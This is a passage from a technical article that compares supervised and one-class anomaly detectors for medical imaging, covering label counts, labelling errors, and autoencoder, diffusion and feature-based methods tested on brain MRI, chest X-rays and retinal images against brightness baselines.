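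Le Lan and Dinh accept that developers seldom choose a perverse scale on purpose. But a scanner's software adjusts contrast and resolution before a detector receives the image, and nobody made those adjustments with anomaly detection in mind. A one-class detector can still work well on a well-chosen scale, but choosing that scale involves a guess about what disease looks like, which partly replaces the information that labels would provide.

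### An example with 100 measurements

Suppose a test takes 100 independent measurements (features). In healthy people each one follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A disease raises the average of feature 1 by 3 and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

The likelihood ratio is exp(3x₁ − 4.5), which rises with x₁ and depends on no other feature. The best detector therefore ranks people by feature 1, and its AUROC is 0.98. At a specificity of 95%, it flags everyone with x₁ above 1.645, which includes 91% of ill people.

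A one-class detector is trained only on healthy people, who cluster around zero on all 100 features, so it ranks people by their distance from that point. The squared distance, x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀², averages 100 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 109 in ill people. The increase due to disease is therefore smaller than the ordinary variation among healthy people. The AUROC is 0.67, and at 95% specificity the detector finds 16% of ill people.

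In the earlier screening programme example, with 60 ill people among 10,000, each detector would raise about 497 false alarms. The supervised detector would find about 55 of the 60 ill people, and the one-class detector would find nine or ten.

The supervised detector's advantage grows with the number of irrelevant features. At 95% specificity, ranking by distance finds 85% of ill people with only feature 1, 49% with 10 features, and about 7.5% with 1,000. The supervised detector finds 91% in all three cases.

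If a second disease, absent from the training cases, raises feature 2 by 3 instead, the supervised detector still uses only feature 1, which is normal in these patients.

| | Disease seen in training (feature 1 up) | Unseen disease (feature 2 up) | Unseen disease (feature 1 down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised: AUROC | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Supervised: sensitivity | 91% | 5% | about 0% |
| One-class: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
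| One-class: sensitivity | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The last column shows a disease that lowers feature 1 by 3, on which the supervised detector does worse than guessing. Lau and colleagues describe the same failure with blood pressure. A detector trained on healthy people and patients with high blood pressure will treat a patient with dangerously low pressure as normal, because low readings are even rarer among the known patients than among healthy people.

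In this example, unseen diseases, which shift features other than the first, would have to make up about 87% of all cases before the one-class detector found more ill people than the supervised detector at 95% specificity. However, the supervised detector misses 95% of patients with these diseases.

Other detectors fall between these two. If the training cases include both a disease that raises feature 1 and one that raises feature 2, a detector that flags a high value on either feature finds about 86% of each. If a developer has no labelled cases but knows that any disease will raise a single feature, a rule that flags anyone with a value above 3.28 on any of the 100 features has a specificity of 95% and finds about 42% of ill people, whichever feature the disease affects. That is well short of 91%, but more than twice the distance rule's sensitivity.

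In some respects, the example makes one-class detectors look worse than they are. Real ones usually do more than measure plain distance. Many compress the image, or describe it with features from a network trained on other pictures, which can discard much of the irrelevant variation. Gross disease is also easier to find. If the disease raised its feature by 8 instead of 3, the distance rule would find more than 95% of cases, seen or unseen.

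The example also understates how well supervised detectors find unseen diseases, since different diseases often look alike. Bleeding in the retina, for instance, has several causes. Lian and colleagues measured how far sensitivity falls on unseen retinal diseases (see the comparison on medical images below).

However, this example favours the supervised detector by assuming that it has the exact ratio. Suppose instead that it has the healthy distribution but must learn the disease from labelled cases. It averages those cases and scores each new person by how far they lie in the direction of that average. By my arithmetic, it then detects roughly 22% of ill people after one labelled case, 51% after five, 66% after ten and 86% after 50.

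 A single labelled case is already enough to overtake the one-class detector, because this disease looks the same in everyone who has it.

### How many labelled cases it takes in practice

Real diseases are less uniform, so the number has to come from experiments. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran 30 detection methods on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers from fields such as health care, finance and network security. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and varied the share of training anomalies that were labelled from 1% to 100%. The remaining training cases had no labels. Fourteen of the methods were fully unsupervised.

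With 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods designed to combine a few labels with unlabelled data beat the best method that used no labels. Most supervised classifiers needed 10% to do the same. The median AUROC at 1% was 0.76 for the combined methods and 0.61 for the supervised ones, and at 5% it was 0.81 and 0.73. When random, irrelevant features made up half of the total, supervised methods lost at most 5% of their AUROC, while methods without labels lost up to 10%. This agrees with the example above, although the losses here were much smaller.

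Percentages of anomalies are hard to use when planning how many cases to collect. For example, the "mammography" dataset has 11,183 rows, of which 2.32% are anomalies. About 180 of those anomalies are available for training, and 1% of 180 is about two.

Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the *ADBench* researchers, tested 36 methods on 61 datasets (47 tables, five sets of images, five of text and four of video) in more than 700,000 experiments. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, they counted labels in cases, labelling between one and 50 anomalies for the tables, images and text. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. A detector that guesses at random scores the share of anomalies in the data, and a perfect one scores 1.

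The table gives their averages for three methods. LimiX is a large model trained beforehand on many other data tables. DevNet is a neural network designed for learning from very few anomalies, and CatBoost is a general-purpose classifier built from decision trees.

| Method and data | 1 labelled anomaly | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX, tables | 0.515 | 0.688 | 0.745 | 0.844 |
| DevNet, tables | 0.517 | 0.610 | 0.648 | 0.697 |
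| CatBoost, tables | 0.457 | 0.635 | 0.689 | 0.809 |
| LimiX, images | 0.422 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.754 |
| DevNet, images | 0.333 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.756 |
| CatBoost, images | 0.403 | 0.491 | 0.566 | 0.708 |

The median method without labels scored 0.365 on tables and 0.360 on images. On tables, 12 of 18 methods that use labels beat that score with a single labelled anomaly. On images, only three of 17 beat it with one labelled anomaly, but 15 did with ten. These counts somewhat favour the methods that use labels, because the median is easier to beat than the best method without labels. Results also varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations across datasets of about 0.25 to 0.3.

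The methods designed for anomaly detection quickly lost their advantage as the number of labelled anomalies grew. DevNet matched LimiX on tables with one labelled anomaly but was well behind with five. A hospital with a few dozen labelled cases may do better to start with a good general-purpose classifier than with one of these methods.

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) puts the number of faulty examples needed higher. It compared 14 detectors on simulated factory data, with 1,000 to 10,000 training cases and a test set of 40,000. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, methods that don't use labels did best. Methods that use labels improved sharply at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Extra healthy examples made little difference in most cases.

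The distribution of the anomalies probably explains much of the disagreement. Wheat and colleagues placed their faults in about 200 small clusters on a sphere, so one labelled fault gives little information about the rest. They also used only two or ten features, all relevant. Both choices favour a method that just looks for cases unlike the healthy ones.

*ADBench* tested the effect of shape directly by creating anomalies of known kinds. When the anomalies were scattered evenly over the range of each feature, most methods with labels did worse than the best method without them, as the lemma suggests. When the anomalies formed clusters, a few labels were enough to do better than the best method without them. The comparison favours methods without labels, because the researchers picked the best one for each kind of anomaly after seeing the results, which a hospital with no labelled disease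 cannot do.

The general pattern should carry over to medicine because it follows from the likelihood ratio. Labels help quickly when a disease has a consistent appearance and slowly when it doesn't. But the counts of five or ten are not a reliable guide for scans. The health-care datasets in these benchmarks are small tables, and even the "mammography" one holds measurements, not X-ray images. The benchmark images show everyday objects, digits and factory parts, and a network trained on other pictures had already turned them into lists of features. A scan has far more irrelevant variation than a table, and "diseased" usually covers many conditions, each of which needs its own examples.

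The benchmarks also differ from hospital practice in their healthy cases. They trained both supervised and one-class detectors on unlabelled data with anomalies mixed in, whereas a medical one-class detector usually trains on scans that a doctor has judged normal. Cleaner data would help both kinds of detector, and the benchmarks don't show which would gain more.

### Labels that cover only some diseases

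Labelled cases can also mislead a detector about diseases that are not among them. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) illustrates this with coloured digits. A classifier whose training anomalies were all blue learned to treat the colour blue as the sign of an anomaly, and did not generalise to a cyan five or a yellow eight.

How much harm this does depends on what the labelled cases look like. In the experiments of *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), labelled anomalies that resembled normal cases improved detection of similar anomalies but could greatly worsen detection of different ones. A hospital that labels only subtle early cancers may therefore get a detector that is worse at detecting other abnormalities than one trained without labels.

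Yao and colleagues also studied the opposite case, in which the labelled anomalies were obvious and the unseen ones subtle. DevNet and similar methods did best when every test anomaly was of a known type. Their performance fell sharply as the share of unseen types in the test rose, and at moderate shares they did worse than both general classifiers and pre-trained models such as LimiX. Methods that model only normal cases performed consistently but poorly, usually no better than methods without labels.

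### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors do less harm to the ideal ranking than one might think. Suppose a share a of the cases labelled "diseased" are really healthy, and a share b of those labelled "healthy" are really diseased. A detector that learns perfectly from these labels ranks cases by

r′ = ((1 − a) r + a) / ((1 − b) + b r)

This rises with r whenever a + b is less than 1, so the order of the cases doesn't change. However, wrong labels increase the number of labels needed to reach a given sensitivity. In the example with 100 features, 50 labelled cases give a sensitivity of about 71% if half the labels are wrong, compared with 86% if all are correct. The half-wrong set is about as useful as 12 or 13 correct labels.

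The direction of a labelling error matters when disease is rare. If a reader mislabels 1% of each group in a population of 10,000 with 60 ill people, the "diseased" group will contain about 99 healthy people and 59 ill people, so most of the disease labels are wrong. The 9,841 people labelled "healthy" will include fewer than one ill person. Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry experimentally: calling normal cases anomalous did more damage than calling anomalies normal. In *ADBench*, wrong labels on 5% of cases lowered the median label-using method's AUROC by less than 2%.

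Software that removes suspicious labels does not reliably fix labelling errors. In Yao and colleagues' tests, one such tool raised the scores of the most error-prone methods by 8 to 10 percentage points when normal cases carried anomaly labels, but it lowered the score of TabPFN, another pre-trained model for tables, by about 3 points. The tool probably also removed difficult cases that were correctly labelled.

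The reassuring formula no longer applies when labelling errors are not random, which is often the case in medicine. Doctors overlook faint abnormalities more often than obvious ones, so a detector trained on their reports learns to classify faint abnormalities as normal. In the Danish chest X-ray study described earlier, 63% of the X-rays were abnormal, and the hospital reports identified 87.2% of those. If a developer had used the reports as labels, at least 18% of the X-rays labelled normal would have been abnormal. Careful readers can also label the same X-ray differently, because there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray.

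This problem also affects one-class detectors, because their healthy training set relies on the same reports. *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) tested the effect of including diseased chest X-rays in that set. The paper's method kept an AUROC above 0.8 on one dataset even when half the training images were abnormal, but another method, CutPaste, got much worse as the share of healthy images fell.

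### Rare diseases and the cost of labels

Many diseases are too rare to provide the numbers of cases given above. If a condition affects one person in 100,000, a developer needs the records of about five million people to find 50 cases, and then needs other cases for testing. *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* (2023) gives this scarcity as the main reason to learn from normal images alone. Some rare heart conditions have this problem, and a later section describes detectors that combine a few cases of them with a model of normal data.

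Labelling takes expert time even for more common diseases. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection for Capsule Endoscopy Using Ensemble Learning Strategies* (2025), which uses pictures from a camera that the patient swallows, notes that supervised training ideally needs large labelled datasets, which medicine often lacks. A radiologist would have to read about 8,300 scans to find 50 cases of a disease that affects 60 people in 10,000, which would take some 280 hours at two minutes per scan. Searching biopsy results or discharge records is much faster, but it finds only the cases that doctors have already diagnosed.

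Collecting labelled cases of disease is usually a better use of effort than collecting more healthy scans. Wheat and colleagues saw little benefit from extra healthy examples, and Yao and colleagues found that adding large amounts of unlabelled data barely helped when only one anomaly was labelled. With 50 labelled anomalies, however, raising the number of unlabelled cases to 1,000 improved some methods by more than 0.40 on the precision–recall measure.

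Coarser labels also save time, because marking a whole recording as abnormal is quicker than marking the abnormal minutes. On surveillance videos, Yao and colleagues gave every clip the label of its whole video, and a method not designed for video scored 0.453, slightly above the best specialised method at 0.441. It is less certain that this would work for a long EEG with one brief seizure, since nearly every stretch labelled "abnormal" would be normal.

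## How detectors trained only on healthy cases work and where they fail

Developers with few or no labelled cases of disease can't estimate the likelihood ratio, so they score an image by how far it departs from healthy ones. *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) covers 89 studies that do this. Most detectors rebuild the image and measure the difference between the original and the copy. Others compare the image's features with those of healthy images, or learn from healthy images that have been artificially damaged. Each approach misses diseases that don't fit its assumptions.

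### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, as the retinal model of Han and colleagues does. Its encoder turns the image x into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an image x̂. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average squared difference between x and x̂ on healthy images. In the standard autoencoder that Cai and colleagues built for their comparison of 30 methods, the encoder compresses an image of 64 by 64 pixels to 16 numbers.

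Such a short list can hold only what healthy images have in common. The model should therefore reconstruct a tumour as ordinary tissue, and the anomaly score of each pixel, |x − x̂|, should be high there. To score the whole image, developers take either the highest pixel score or the average. In *Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues (2023) used the highest for brain scans and retinal photographs, because a small lesion hardly changes an average. For chest X-rays they used the average, because text markers and other artefacts would often produce the highest pixel score.

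The first failure occurs when the autoencoder copies the lesion. Training rewards accurate copies of healthy images but never penalises an accurate copy of a tumour, and a network that can reproduce edges and textures in general may reproduce the tumour's too. The difference between the image and its copy is then small, and the tumour goes unflagged. On microscope images of tissue, Cai and colleagues' autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.368, worse than guessing, because it usually rebuilt cancerous tissue more accurately than healthy tissue.

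Shortening the list makes copying harder, but it doesn't help with every disease. When Cai and colleagues cut the list from 16 numbers to four, the AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.729 on one set of chest X-rays but fell from 0.859 to 0.708 on brain tumours. A developer without diseased cases can't tell which length suits the disease. Another remedy, which stores typical healthy patterns and makes the decoder work from those, raised the AUROC on the chest X-rays only to 0.696.

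The opposite failure is blur, where an autoencoder that compresses heavily loses fine healthy detail as well as lesions, and the lost detail also shows up as a difference. Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* that these errors can easily overshadow the lesion. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.5 and a lesion of 100 pixels has a brightness of 0.7. If the autoencoder replaces the lesion perfectly with healthy tissue, each lesion pixel scores 0.2. At the edge of the brain, brightness drops from 0.5 to 0, so a copy that misplaces the edge by one pixel is wrong by 0.5 there. If 300 edge pixels have this error, any threshold that marks the lesion marks them too. The marked area is then 400 pixels, only 100 of them lesion, and the Dice is 0.4 despite the perfect replacement.

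Some developers allow for the blur by training the network to predict its own error at each pixel and dividing the squared difference by that prediction, so an edge has to differ more than usual to score highly. In Cai and colleagues' tests, this raised the AUROC on the chest X-rays from 0.675 to 0.865. It did not improve tumour marking, where the Dice was 0.359 against 0.392 for the plain autoencoder. The plain autoencoder did similarly well on the chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.875, when Cai and colleagues compared the two images through a second network, trained on ordinary photographs, instead of pixel by pixel.

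### Diffusion models and the noise level

A diffusion model avoids blur because it doesn't compress the image. In training, software mixes a healthy image x with random noise ε:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot. A network learns to predict ε so the software can subtract it. To test a scan, the software adds noise up to a chosen level and then removes it in many small steps. The network fills in healthy-looking tissue wherever the noise has hidden the original, and the score is again the difference between the original and the result.

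A diffusion model's output depends heavily on the noise level. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, a protocol for testing such detectors on brain MRI, note that diffusion models tend either to copy the anomaly or to invent healthy tissue that differs from the patient's own. They copy the anomaly when there is too little noise to hide it, and they invent tissue when there is so much noise that the patient's anatomy disappears too.

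There may be no noise level that avoids both problems. Suppose a lesion is 0.2 brighter than the tissue around it, ε has a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel, and a is 0.5. Mixing shrinks the lesion's contrast to 0.14 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, which hides the lesion in any single pixel. But averaged over a lesion of 400 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.035, so the lesion stands out by four standard deviations and the network can rebuild it. A four-pixel brain fold with the same contrast stands out by only 0.4 standard deviations, so the network can't reliably recover it.

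Lowering the lesion's signal to one standard deviation takes much more noise (a of about 0.06). At that level, a four-pixel fold would need ten times the lesion's contrast to stand out as much. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel therefore erases fine anatomy well before it erases a large lesion, whereas detection requires erasing the lesion first.

Noise that varies smoothly, in patches, such as simplex noise, hides large lesions better. On brain tumours, Cai and colleagues found a Dice of 0.181 for a diffusion model with pixel-by-pixel noise and 0.515 for the same model with simplex noise. Other designs limit how much of the image the model may change. AutoDDPM first marks suspicious regions, then regenerates only those and stitches them into the original scan. This protects the rest of the anatomy, but any lesion the first step misses stays in the image. Some newer models also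 give the network a compressed description of the patient's scan to keep the result close to that patient's brain.

### Comparing features with stored healthy examples

Feature comparison skips the rebuilding. AnomalyDINO, one of the detectors that Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested, cuts a scan into small square patches and passes them through DINOv2, a network that learned from a large collection of ordinary pictures. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. The software stores the features of patches from healthy scans, 50 brains in this case, and scores a new patch u by its distance to the nearest stored one:

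a(u) = min over stored g of (1 − cos(f(u), g))

Here f(u) is the list of features for patch u, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A patch that resembles any stored healthy patch scores near 0. The method needs no training. A patch with an odd texture can score high even if its average brightness is normal.

Other detectors summarise the healthy features instead of storing them. PaDiM calculates the mean and spread of the features at each position in the image and scores a new image by its distance from them. Reverse distillation trains a second network to reproduce the features that a fixed network gives for healthy images, and scores how much their outputs differ. A feature autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the features instead of the pixels. Cai and colleagues' best version reached an AUROC of 0.911 on chest X-rays, compared with 0.675 for the pixel autoencoder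 on the same images.

The main weakness is coarse resolution. The version of DINOv2 in AnomalyDINO describes each patch of 14 by 14 pixels with a single list of numbers, so a lesion of three by three pixels makes up less than 5% of its patch. The other networks also shrink the image as they process it. Developers usually enlarge the resulting map to the size of the scan, but this doesn't bring back the lost detail. Behrendt and colleagues report a partial remedy from Frolova and colleagues (2023), who multiplied a coarse feature map by the finer map of another detector. This improved all the detectors they tried.

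The choice of features matters because what counts as unusual depends on how one represents the image, as Le Lan and Dinh argued for density. A network trained on photographs of animals and furniture learns features that separate animals from furniture. These features often separate diseased from healthy tissue as well, although the network was not trained to do so.

### Training on artificial damage

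A developer can also make artificial diseased cases from healthy images. CutPaste copies a piece of a healthy image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. Foreign patch interpolation blends in a piece of another healthy image, and Poisson image interpolation does the same but matches the brightness gradients so that no seam is visible. A network then learns to find the altered area, and at test time its output for each pixel is the anomaly score.

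This amounts to supervised training with made-up disease. The developer invents the p(x | disease) term of the likelihood ratio, and the detector is most sensitive to real lesions that resemble the pasted ones. When Cai and colleagues trained four detectors of this kind to mark brain tumours, the best Dice score was 0.239, well below the plain autoencoder's 0.392.

Artificial anomalies work better when knowledge of anatomy guides their placement. AnatPaste uses an outline of the lungs to decide where to paste patches, and a detector trained with it reached an AUROC of 0.884 on the chest X-rays. On retinal photographs of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, the same method scored 0.718, below the plain autoencoder's 0.790. A lung outline doesn't help place patches on images of the eye, and a pasted patch looks nothing like the gradual change that glaucoma causes.

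A denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise added to healthy scans. *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022) describes a version that uses coarse noise, generated at low resolution and enlarged into soft blobs. The network has no narrow bottleneck, and skip connections carry fine detail from input to output, so healthy tissue stays sharp. At test time, the network should remove a tumour as if it were another blob. Of all the methods Cai and colleagues tried, this one was best at marking tumours, with a Dice score of 0.711.

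### The same designs on four kinds of lesion

That success depends on the tumours looking like blobs. Lagogiannis and colleagues ran 13 one-class methods on brain MRI, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They trained the brain detectors on 652 healthy adults and tested them on tumours and strokes. The scans used two standard MRI settings, T1 and T2, which give tissues different contrasts. Tumours are large on both, but they tend to be bright on T2 and are neither bright nor dark on T1. The strokes are smaller and dark, and the diabetic eye lesions are tiny.

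The table gives the best Dice score each method could reach when the threshold was chosen using the expert outlines. A hospital would get lower scores because it would have to set the threshold without outlines for its new scans.

| Method | How it scores | Tumours, T2 | Tumours, T1 | Strokes, T1 | Diabetic eye lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Rebuilds pixels | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
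| Denoising autoencoder | Removes coarse noise | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Feature autoencoder | Rebuilds features | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Reverse distillation | Compares two networks' features | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PaDiM | Distance from healthy features | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Poisson image interpolation | Trained on artificial damage | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random scores | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

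The denoising autoencoder nearly matched the best method on T2 tumours, but its Dice score fell by more than half on T1, even though the tumours were just as large. Its training noise consists of bright and dark blobs, so it is unlikely to remove a lesion that is neither. The variational autoencoder, which adds a constraint that keeps the compressed lists in an orderly range, also did much worse on T1. The score |x − x̂| is close to zero wherever a lesion is as bright as the healthy tissue that replaces it, even if the replacement is perfect.

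The feature methods held up better on T1 tumours, probably because a change of texture alters the features even when average brightness stays the same. On the smaller strokes, PaDiM fell to 0.13 and the variational autoencoder overtook it at 0.20, which would be expected if coarse features blur small lesions. The eye lesions don't fit that explanation, because they were the smallest and two feature methods did best on them. Coarse features are a handicap, but the choice of network and layers also matters. The feature autoencoder's lead deserves some caution, since several of the same researchers developed it and say they designed it to do well on the T1 tumours.

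Because a one-class detector flags anything unusual, it can also label a case correctly for a reason unrelated to disease. The feature autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.77 for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, yet its map of the abnormal area was useless in the example that Lagogiannis and colleagues show. They could not rule out that it was reacting to patients in odd positions or to damaged images. Cai and colleagues found a clearer case in a public set of bowel endoscopy pictures. The normal pictures all had a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, and most of the abnormal ones had a black thumbnail or none. A plain autoencoder scored an AUROC of 0.995 on that set, but the thumbnail alone was enough to classify most of the pictures.

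In brain scans, as in chest X-rays, what is normal depends on the patient's age. Behrendt and colleagues note that enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, are common in old age but may be a sign of disease in a young person. A detector that ignores age treats both patients the same way.

### A test on 171 brain abnormalities

Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, tested how well detectors that rebuild the scan can find abnormalities other than bright tumours. They trained 14 such detectors on T1 scans of healthy brains, 581 from one public collection and 131 from another. The first test set contained 171 abnormalities of 13 kinds, including swelling, masses and small lesions, each boxed by an expert. The second contained scans of 420 people with strokes.

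An abnormality counted as found if the detector flagged at least 10% of the pixels in the box around it. This rule is lenient because a detector that flags much of the brain will often pass it. The F1 score corrects for this by penalising flagged pixels on healthy tissue. The table gives the best possible Dice score on the strokes for eight of the 14 methods.

| Method | Found, of 171 | F1 | Dice, strokes |
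|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 25 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Variational autoencoder | 90 | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| Diffusion, pixel-by-pixel noise | 114 | 0.146 | 0.082 |
| Diffusion, simplex noise | 133 | 0.231 | 0.178 |
| RA (autoencoder with adversarial training) | 142 | 0.397 | 0.145 |
| Patched diffusion | 153 | 0.276 | 0.170 |
| PHANES (regenerates masked regions) | 157 | 0.391 | 0.218 |
| AutoDDPM | 159 | 0.415 | 0.183 |

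AutoDDPM found 93% of the abnormalities, while the plain autoencoder found 15% because it copied diseased tissue into its output. The autoencoder scored well on a measure of how faithfully it reproduced healthy scans, but badly on two measures of whether it turned diseased tissue into healthy tissue. The two diffusion models in the middle of the table differ in the noise they use, and the one with smoother noise did better on every measure. Smoother noise also did better in Cai and colleagues' tests.

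The F1 scores are much less impressive than the counts. Under the published formula, a found lesion contributes 2 / (2 + r), where r is the number of healthy pixels flagged for every correctly flagged one, and a missed lesion contributes nothing. AutoDDPM's average corresponds to an r of about 2.5 on the lesions it found, and the plain autoencoder's to more than 11, so even the best method flagged more than twice as much healthy tissue as diseased tissue. Patched diffusion found 11 more abnormalities than RA but had a much lower F1 because it flagged more healthy tissue. The 93% is also not a sensitivity in the sense a clinic needs, since the results don't include the share of healthy people whom the same threshold would flag.

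All the methods segmented small strokes poorly. For strokes under 71 pixels in 128-by-128 images, the best Dice score was 0.086, from AutoDDPM. For the largest strokes, PHANES reached 0.544. The ranking may partly reflect the fact that the group that ran the test also developed AutoDDPM.

Bercea and colleagues then asked 16 radiologists, three board-certified and 13 still in training, to rate images without knowing where they came from. Each rated 180 images in random order: 30 real scans without disease and 30 rebuilt scans from each of five methods. They scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism, quality and how healthy the brain appeared. The real scans scored only slightly higher for realism than the rebuilt ones, and AutoDDPM's images often passed as real. RA's images looked about as healthy as the real scans, but AutoDDPM's looked less healthy, especially where it had to replace a large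 diseased area. The experienced radiologists told real from rebuilt scans better than the trainees did.

These ratings are good evidence that the models can generate realistic brain images, but weaker evidence that they can detect disease, which requires reconstructing a healthy version of the same patient's brain. A model could get top ratings by replacing each scan with a different healthy person's, and |x − x̂| would then be high across the whole brain. The radiologists couldn't have noticed this because they never saw an original beside its reconstruction. The researchers compared each pair only by computer, inside and outside the diseased area.

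### Do these detectors beat a brightness threshold?

*Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* (Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2021) showed that a brightness threshold, which needs no training, marked tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions on FLAIR scans better than several trained anomaly detectors did. FLAIR is an MRI setting that suppresses the signal from fluid, which leaves these tumours and lesions among the brightest parts of the image. The method marks every pixel above a certain brightness.

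Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer methods. They trained on 4,211 tumour-free FLAIR slices and tested on slices from 200 other scans, with tumour in 1,948 of the test slices. Using brightness alone gave a best possible Dice of 0.587.

| Method | Best possible Dice, tumours on FLAIR |
|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.711 |
| Brightness alone | 0.587 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.580 |
| Feature autoencoder | 0.528 |
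| Diffusion, simplex noise | 0.515 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.392 |
| Best method trained on pasted damage | 0.239 |

Only the denoising autoencoder did better than the brightness baseline. AutoDDPM's result varied by 0.025 between training runs, so it counts as a tie with the baseline. The trained detectors should have had an advantage, because their healthy slices came from the same collection of tumour patients as the test slices, with similar scanners and settings.

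In October 2026, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee reported the opposite result for T2 scans. They trained or built four detectors on healthy T2 scans from two London hospitals and tested them on 312 people with brain tumours. Three rebuild the scan, and the fourth is AnomalyDINO. To compare the detectors fairly with thresholded T2 brightness, they set every method's threshold so that it marked the same average volume of healthy tissue per patient, and repeated the comparison at 5, 10, 20 and 40 cubic centimetres. The tumours had a median volume of 92 cubic centimetres.

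Every detector beat T2 brightness at every volume. At 20 cubic centimetres, the three that rebuild the scan beat it by 0.44 to 0.46 in Dice, and AnomalyDINO beat it by 0.098. The reported figures imply a Dice of about 0.08 for T2 brightness and 0.52 to 0.54 for the three that rebuild the scan. The thresholds came from the test patients, which makes the comparison fair, but a hospital couldn't reproduce it exactly. A later section covers how thresholds carry over to new patients.

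Most of the disagreement comes from the type of scan. Fluid is bright on T2, so a brightness threshold marks the ventricles and the fluid around the brain first, and reaches its limit on wrongly marked healthy tissue before it finds much of the tumour. A trained detector can learn that fluid belongs in those places. This helps much less on FLAIR, where fluid is dark. Lagogiannis and colleagues left FLAIR out of their tests because it would mostly have measured how well the models find white objects. So the T2 result doesn't overturn the 2021 one, which was about FLAIR.

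The older detectors also improved little on brightness thresholding for FLAIR scans because of how they compute their scores. If the rebuilt scan x̂ is a blurred, average-looking brain, then x − x̂ is roughly the brightness of the original scan x minus a smooth background. Thresholding that difference is close to thresholding brightness, with added errors at the edges. The denoising autoencoder avoids this because it keeps healthy tissue sharp.

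*MIRTO* also compares its detectors, which used only T2 scans, with a simple brightness score from the same patients' FLAIR scans. Within the average patient, FLAIR brightness ranked tumour above healthy tissue with an AUROC 0.018 higher than the best detector's. When the researchers pooled the tissue of all the patients, its AUROC was 0.071 lower. Its Dice was never higher than that of the three detectors that rebuild the scan.

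A likely reason is that MRI brightness has no fixed unit. The researchers rescaled each scan by its own average and spread, so the same number can mean different things in two patients. A large bright tumour raises both the average and the spread, which lowers its rescaled brightness. Cai and colleagues also used one threshold for all patients, but they picked the best one for the test slices, whereas the *MIRTO* thresholds for the FLAIR comparison came from 24 other patients. That difference probably explains part of why FLAIR did well in one study and less well in the other.

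Brightness alone competes with trained detectors only where disease is bright. On Cai and colleagues' chest X-rays it had an AUROC of 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, and at least one version of every kind of detector described above did far better. For tumours on FLAIR, though, a detector's Dice score doesn't show that training helped unless the score for brightness alone is reported beside it. The newest rebuilding detectors may well beat brightness on FLAIR, given how they did on T2, but *MIRTO* did not test them there.

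## Supervised and one-class detectors compared on the same medical images

The tests on brain scans mostly compared one-class detectors with one another and with a brightness threshold. A hospital that has some labelled cases of disease also needs to know how much better a detector trained on them would perform. Measuring this means training both kinds of detector on the same images and testing them on the same patients, which few researchers have done. Lian and colleagues made the fullest comparison so far, using images of the eye.

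### How the eye benchmark works

The retinal training images came from two public collections and comprised 23,361 normal photographs and 16,388 abnormal ones. The abnormal photographs showed diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes), age-related macular degeneration, glaucoma or severe short-sightedness. The test images came from two other collections, RIADD and JSIEC. RIADD contains all four conditions and JSIEC all but macular degeneration, and both also contain diseases absent from the training images.

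For OCT scans, the training images were 25,840 normal and 53,702 abnormal scans from the OCT 2017 collection, which covers three diseases. Lian and colleagues tested the detectors on other scans from that collection and on two external sets, OCTDL and OCTID, which again mix seen and unseen diseases.

The team used labels for one third of the training images. If they drew that third evenly, the supervised detector had about 5,500 labelled diseased photographs and 17,900 labelled diseased OCT scans, far more than the maximum of about 50 in the general benchmarks.

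They compared six existing detectors:

- DRA, the supervised detector, learned from the labelled normal and abnormal images.
- PatchCore, SimpleNet and EDC, the one-class detectors, learned from the labelled normal images only. PatchCore compares image patches with stored healthy ones, much as AnomalyDINO does.
- DDAD-ASR, the semi-supervised detector, learned from the labelled normal images and the unlabelled ones.
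- SoftPatch, the fully unsupervised detector, learned from all the images without using any labels.

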